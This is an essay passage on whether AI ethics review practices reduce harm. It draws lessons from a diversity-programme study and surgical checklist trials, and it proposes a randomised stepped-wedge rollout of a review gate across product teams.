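Researchers have measured the results of some employers' attempts to change managers' decisions in other areas. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published a study of 708 American workplaces. They combined a survey of each employer's diversity programmes with the workforce figures it had reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They then estimated how the share of women and Black people in management changed after a workplace adopted each programme.

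Training meant to reduce managers' prejudice was among the least effective programmes. Networking and mentoring had modest effects. The broadest gains came when an employer made somebody responsible for progress, such as full-time staff or a committee. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of holding a management job rose by about 19% for white women, 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. These are relative gains from a low starting point, so a 27% rise in the odds would take a group from 2% of managers to about 2.5%.

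Training and networking also worked better in workplaces that had made someone responsible. Kalev and colleagues suggest that a general goal gets lost in everyday work unless someone's job includes pursuing it. Trying to change managers' attitudes, by contrast, leaves each manager to decide what to do next.

The parallel with AI ethics is fairly close, because in both cases a company asks busy managers to pursue a goal that doesn't count toward their other targets. The parallel suggests that ethics training will probably disappoint if no one is responsible for the results. But the study wasn't an experiment, and employers that appoint a committee may already have decided to promote more women. Diversity also has an agreed measure that employers report every year, whereas a committee on chatbot dependence would first have to decide what to count.

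### Lessons from surgical checklists

Surgery provides more detailed evidence of what happens when a successful procedure becomes compulsory. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist makes an operating team pause to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient needs antibiotics. Alex Haynes and colleagues published the first large trial in 2009, covering about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, and reported that deaths fell by almost half.

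The Canadian province of Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues studied about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. They reported in 2014 that neither deaths nor complications had fallen significantly. A year later, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a trial from two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments began using the checklist in random order.

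| Study | Deaths without checklist | Deaths with checklist | Complications without checklist | Complications with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight countries (2009)** | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **Ontario (2014)** | 0.71% | 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% | 3.82%, not significant |
| **Norway (2015)** | 1.6% | 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% | 11.5% |

The studies counted complications differently, so the rates are comparable only within each row. Ontario's result is compatible with a drop of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the drop of nearly half in the first trial.

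Several explanations are plausible. Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, so there was less harm for the checklist to prevent. The first trial compared each hospital only with its own past, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in a commentary on the Ontario study that many teams there had probably not used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it in well over 90% of operations, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon carries on working. The hospitals in the first trial had volunteered, and local teams had introduced the checklist with training and feedback.

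Leape's explanation fits means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows a procedure without getting its benefits. This explanation is also the most worrying for AI companies, because a law that requires every team to complete an assessment can't easily make them think about it.

In other ways, AI teams face a harder task than surgeons. Many items on the surgical checklist are reminders to take steps that good evidence already supports, such as giving antibiotics at the right time. An AI assessment often requires a team to discover an unknown harm and invent the remedy. A surgical team also has little to gain from skipping a check, while a product team may miss its launch date by completing one. A short checklist might therefore work better for catching known problems, such as error rates that differ by group, than for finding new ones.

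### Why it is hard to measure prevented harm

Companies can refuse to let researchers study their teams, and they have commercial and legal reasons to do so. Cowgill and colleagues avoided this problem by using students and freelancers, and Jarvers avoided it by studying his own employer. After preparatory interviews, McNamara and colleagues concluded that participants might not be comfortable discussing their own ethical decisions face to face, so they used invented situations in their experiment.

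When a review prevents a harm, there is also no victim to count. But AI developers, unlike surgeons, can rerun the rejected version of a system and compare it with the repaired one. In the retailer's tests, for example, the repaired filter passed 400 more people from group B than the original did. If the company saved both versions each time a reviewer demanded a change, it could add up the differences. It still wouldn't know which repairs the product team would have made without a reviewer.

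Better monitoring can make a careful company look worse. A team that asks users about dependence will record more cases than a team that never asks, even if the first team's chatbot does less harm. Researchers therefore need to apply the same test to every team's product instead of comparing the teams' own incident reports.

Companies that adopt ethics practices also differ in other ways from those that don't. When James Bessen and colleagues surveyed AI start-ups in 2022, 58% had a set of ethical principles. Start-ups that had already raised money from institutional investors, or had been affected by privacy law, were more likely to have one. If their products turned out safer, the cause might be the funding, the privacy law or the principles.

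### Introducing a gate in random order

A company that plans to introduce a review gate could run the rollout as an experiment. Suppose it has 120 product teams. It randomly divides them into four groups of 30, and each quarter another group starts using the gate. This is a stepped-wedge trial, the design the Norwegian hospitals used.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
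|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | No gate | Gate | Gate | Gate | Gate |
| **Group 2** | No gate | No gate | Gate | Gate | Gate |
| **Group 3** | No gate | No gate | No gate | Gate | Gate |
| **Group 4** | No gate | No gate | No gate | No gate | Gate |

Every quarter, outside testers examine one new project from each team without knowing whether it went through the gate. They use standards set in advance to decide whether the project has a serious problem, such as a much higher error rate for one group. Because they compare teams within the same quarter, a new language model or law that affects everyone won't distort the result.

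Suppose the testers find a serious problem in 40% of projects without the gate, and the company hopes to reduce that to 25%. A simple comparison would need about 156 projects with the gate and 156 without, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. Introducing the gate gradually roughly doubles those numbers, because no team has it in the first quarter and every team has it in the last, so teams can't be compared with each other in those quarters. The schedule above would supply 300 projects of each kind, which is about enough. A company that reviews as many products as Microsoft could run such a trial alone, but smaller companies would have to run one together.

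A gate could look successful simply by stopping projects, including useful ones, so the company should follow every project from the day a team registers it and report how many it cancelled and how long the others took. For at least some products, researchers should also follow the people affected for several months, because testers may miss harms such as growing dependence.

Few companies could train 120 teams at once, so some teams would have to wait anyway. The draw only determines which ones, though some staff may object to leaving any team without a safeguard. The company should keep its existing reviews for dangerous systems throughout. Engineers in the waiting groups may copy ideas from colleagues who already use the gate, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

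A company could use the same design to compare reviewers who can block a release with reviewers who can only advise, or a gate alone with a gate plus a named executive who is accountable for the result. Deng and colleagues call for research on how such practices work in combination, and the diversity study suggests the combination matters. Executives may hesitate because the trial could show that their gate has no effect or that their products cause harm. The company should therefore publish the plan before the first quarter, state what result would lead it to change or drop the gate, and give the outside testers the right to publish whatever they find.
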